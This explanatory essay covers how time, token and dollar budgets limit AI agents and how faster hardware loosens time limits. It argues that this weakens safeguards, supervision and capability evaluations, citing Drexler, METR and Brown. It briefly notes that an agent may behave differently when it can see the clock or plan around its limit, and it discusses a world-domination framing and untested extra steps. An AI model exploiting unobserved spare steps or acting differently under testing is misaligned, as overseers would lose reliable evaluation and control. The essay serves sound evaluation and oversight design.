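Researchers often state compute in chip-hours, which behave more like a time limit. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that testing one new model design on The Well, a scientific machine-learning benchmark, takes about 960 hours on an H100 chip. The chip's name is essential because 960 hours on a chip twice as fast would allow twice the arithmetic.

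### What speed costs

Providers currently charge about double for faster service. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a million output tokens from that model cost $40 at standard speed and $80 in fast mode, which is up to 2.5 times as fast. The prices for Opus 5.5 are $20 and $40. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists GPT-6 Astra at $100 in fast mode, and CloudZero, which helps businesses track cloud spending, gives the model's standard price as $50.

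The surcharge has fallen quickly. When Anthropic introduced fast mode in early 2026, it charged up to six times the standard rate for the same 2.5-fold speedup, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. Under a fixed dollar budget, switching to fast mode would then have left an agent with as little as a sixth of its tokens, compared with half now.

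Slower service can be cheaper than the standard rate. Anthropic takes 50% off for batch processing, in which the customer submits many requests together and collects the answers later. The $2.16 in the example buys 54,000 Opus 5.5 tokens in fast mode, 108,000 at standard speed and 216,000 in a batch. Under a money cap, then, an operator who pays for speed gives up deliberation. (Batches suit independent attempts better than a loop, where each step has to wait for the last.)

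Under a time limit, fast mode allows extra steps, but they are expensive. At 2.5 times the speed, the example agent's steps take 64 seconds each, so it completes 56 in an hour for $6.72. That is 20 more steps than at standard speed, for an extra $4.56. Each extra step costs about 23 cents, compared with 6 cents for an ordinary step, because the higher price applies to all 56. With another 33 minutes, the agent could take 20 extra steps at standard speed for $1.20.

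The speed may also drop during a run. Anthropic says that Claude Code returns to standard speed and prices when a user reaches the fast-mode rate limit, and OpenAI may move some requests to standard processing after use rises rapidly. If the example agent lost fast mode halfway through its hour, it would complete 46 steps instead of 56.

Switching speeds also costs money, because each mode has its own cache of processed text. Turning on fast mode in an Opus 5.5 session with 200,000 tokens of history costs $1.60 for the history alone, compared with 4 cents to read it from the standard cache.

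Some charges don't depend on tokens. Anthropic bills $10 per 1,000 web searches and, for agents it hosts, 8 cents per hour of running time. A money cap can therefore limit some tool use that a token cap misses, but it doesn't limit unbilled work, such as a long test on the operator's own computer.

### When the machine changes and the limit doesn't

An operator who tests the example agent under a one-hour limit never sees more than 36 steps. After the server becomes four times as fast, the same limit allows 65 steps, and nobody has watched this agent take steps 37 to 65. The operator may not notice the change, because the weights, the prompts and the written limit are the same.

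The upgrade has weakened a safeguard for systems meant to do one bounded job and stop, though nobody decided to weaken it. The case for such systems comes partly from *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), which describes advanced AI as a range of services instead of a single agent with open-ended goals. Drexler expects developers to optimize services to deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". Optimization tends to remove abilities that a task doesn't need, because they use computation, just as a race car has no room for a busload of passengers. Drexler writes that optimized components will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination".

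Those phrases don't specify a unit, and a time bound in seconds would create the spare time that Drexler wants to exclude, because a component that just meets its deadline on one machine has time left over on a faster one. This matters more for agents built on general-purpose models, which keep a wide range of abilities whatever their job, than for the narrow systems that Drexler has in mind. A translation program that can't plan a route won't gain that ability by running longer.

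Drexler also suggests penalizing a system for the computation it uses, at a rate that developers choose and need not match to the market price. If the penalty is based on the number of operations, it stays the same when chips get faster or cheaper.

After an upgrade, an operator has to shorten a time limit to keep it equally tight, whereas a step cap can stay the same. For the example agent, 33 minutes on the new server allows the same 36 steps as an hour on the old one. But the right correction varies by job. A job that only generates text would need a limit of 15 minutes, while one that mostly waits for a compiler would need nearly the full hour.

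Another option is to test the agent well beyond its expected number of steps. The example agent can take at most 90 steps in an hour, however fast the model becomes. Testing it for 90 steps at the original speed would take two and a half hours and would cover any later speedup of the model, but not of the tools. An agent that can see the clock may also behave differently in the longer test.

### Why time limits are still useful

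Only a limit in seconds restricts how long an agent is active. With only a step cap, a single command could run indefinitely. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) therefore caps output tokens, model calls, tool calls and elapsed time together, and on some tasks also stops any shell command after 30 minutes. The paper increases a model's budget by multiplying every cap by the same factor, whereas a speedup loosens only the time cap.

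Duration matters because an agent can affect the world for as long as it runs. During that time it may hold passwords, occupy a shared computer or change files that other people are using. Supervision also depends on people's working hours. If the person responsible for an agent goes home at six, the agent needs to stop by six, even if it has half its tokens left.

However, a time limit doesn't limit how much the agent does while it is active. Someone who reviews each of the example agent's steps as it happens has 100 seconds per step at the original speed and 55 at four times the speed. A limit of 36 actions an hour would preserve the reviewer's 100 seconds on average, on any server. ZeroClaw, one of the harnesses that Zhou and colleagues tested, allows 200 actions an hour, which wouldn't slow the example agent.

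Combining a time limit with a token limit also reduces the effect of an upgrade. Suppose each of the example agent's steps uses 13,000 tokens of a budget like the one in *Agent in a Bottle*. Ten hours at the original speed allow 360 steps, and 5 million tokens allow 384, so time runs out first. At four times the speed, ten hours would allow 654 steps, but the agent runs out of tokens after 384, so the upgrade adds 24 steps instead of 294.

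### Evaluations at more than one budget

Suppose an evaluator gives the example agent an hour and reports that it can't break into a test network. The evaluator has tested only what the agent can do in 36 steps. A user with a faster server can get 65 steps in an hour from the same weights, and might succeed. A token cap avoids this problem, although a low cap can also understate what a model can do, as AISI found.

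In a July 2026 note, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviews several ways of measuring ability when results depend on the resources an agent uses. METR treats an agent's score as a function s(x), where x is the amount of money, tokens or time used. Most evaluations report the score at one fixed x. METR considers that sufficient if scores reliably level off at a fairly low x, but not if they keep rising at high x. In that case, an evaluator can report how much the score rises as x increases, or the x an agent needs to reach a given score.

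The choice of x also determines how a speedup appears in the results. If x is time, the example agent at four times the speed reaches every score in 55% of the original time, so its curve moves left. If x is tokens, the curve stays where it is. If x is money and the faster service costs double, the curve moves right.

The choice of unit also affects comparisons with people. METR describes a measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a person with the same budget. METR thinks that on most current tasks people gain more than agents from additional spending, so people eventually overtake agents. Speeding up the agent raises the horizon if the budget is in hours, but lowers it if the budget is in dollars, because of the surcharge for speed. METR considers money the more natural unit for comparing people and agents, and recommends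 counting every cost, including the cost of running experiments.

METR also says that agents and people should ideally know their budget and how their work will be scored, though it was unclear in July how much this affected results. Cole and colleagues have since found that the effect depends on the model. The stated limit affected Opus's results, but on the aircraft-design task it made no difference to GLM-5.3. They conclude that the stated time limit is one of the conditions of an evaluation as well as a cap on computation. A reader therefore needs to know both the limit the agent was given and the time it used to interpret a result.

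In *RL for LLMs*, slides for a Stanford lecture, Noam Brown (2026) of OpenAI argues that evaluators should plot scores against compute or time. Brown is especially concerned about tests for catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons. Evaluators typically spend less than $100 on these tests, while a determined state could easily spend $10 million on inference. Brown adds that an ability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year. If so, a safety threshold in dollars would loosen much faster than one in hours, because the same money would buy 10,000 times as much.

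In the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown also proposes changing AI companies' preparedness frameworks to account for realistic use with large amounts of compute. Companies use these frameworks to decide when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards.

How much this would change depends on how long scores keep rising. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, addresses a related worry that rules based on training compute would miss dangerous systems if a model could keep improving simply by computing longer when used. The institute's comparison of benchmark scores shows gains that shrink and then level off beyond a certain number of tokens. This is some reassurance, but the comparison pools different models, and a benchmark score can't rise above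 100%. On harder tasks, the leveling off can come very late. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's cybersecurity suite were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens.

The main argument against testing at many budgets is expense. Hugging Face reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or less than $2 per run. Repeating every run at five budgets, each double the last and starting from the original, would cost up to $1.2 million if the agents used each budget in full. The newsletter Signal to Noise quotes Brown as saying that an accurate evaluation can take dozens of queries on hundreds of problems. At $1 million of inference per query, that would cost billions of dollars for each new model.

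If an agent ignores its budget, evaluators can avoid much of this cost by reusing one long run. Zhou and colleagues did this when they rescored their mathematics agents' attempts under 17 shorter time limits. In 35 of 36 combinations of model, system and benchmark, at least one shorter limit preserved at least 99% of the original accuracy, so a faster server would have raised those scores very little. An agent that plans around its limit needs a separate run for each limit, and AISI is still working on ways to predict large-budget results from cheaper tests.

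Faster generation can shorten the longest evaluations. Brown points out that the only sure way to learn what a model will do after a month of work is to run it for a month. At four times the speed, the example agent would complete the steps of a 30-day run in 16.5 days. No increase in the model's speed could reduce that to less than 12 days, because the tools would still take 40 seconds per step.
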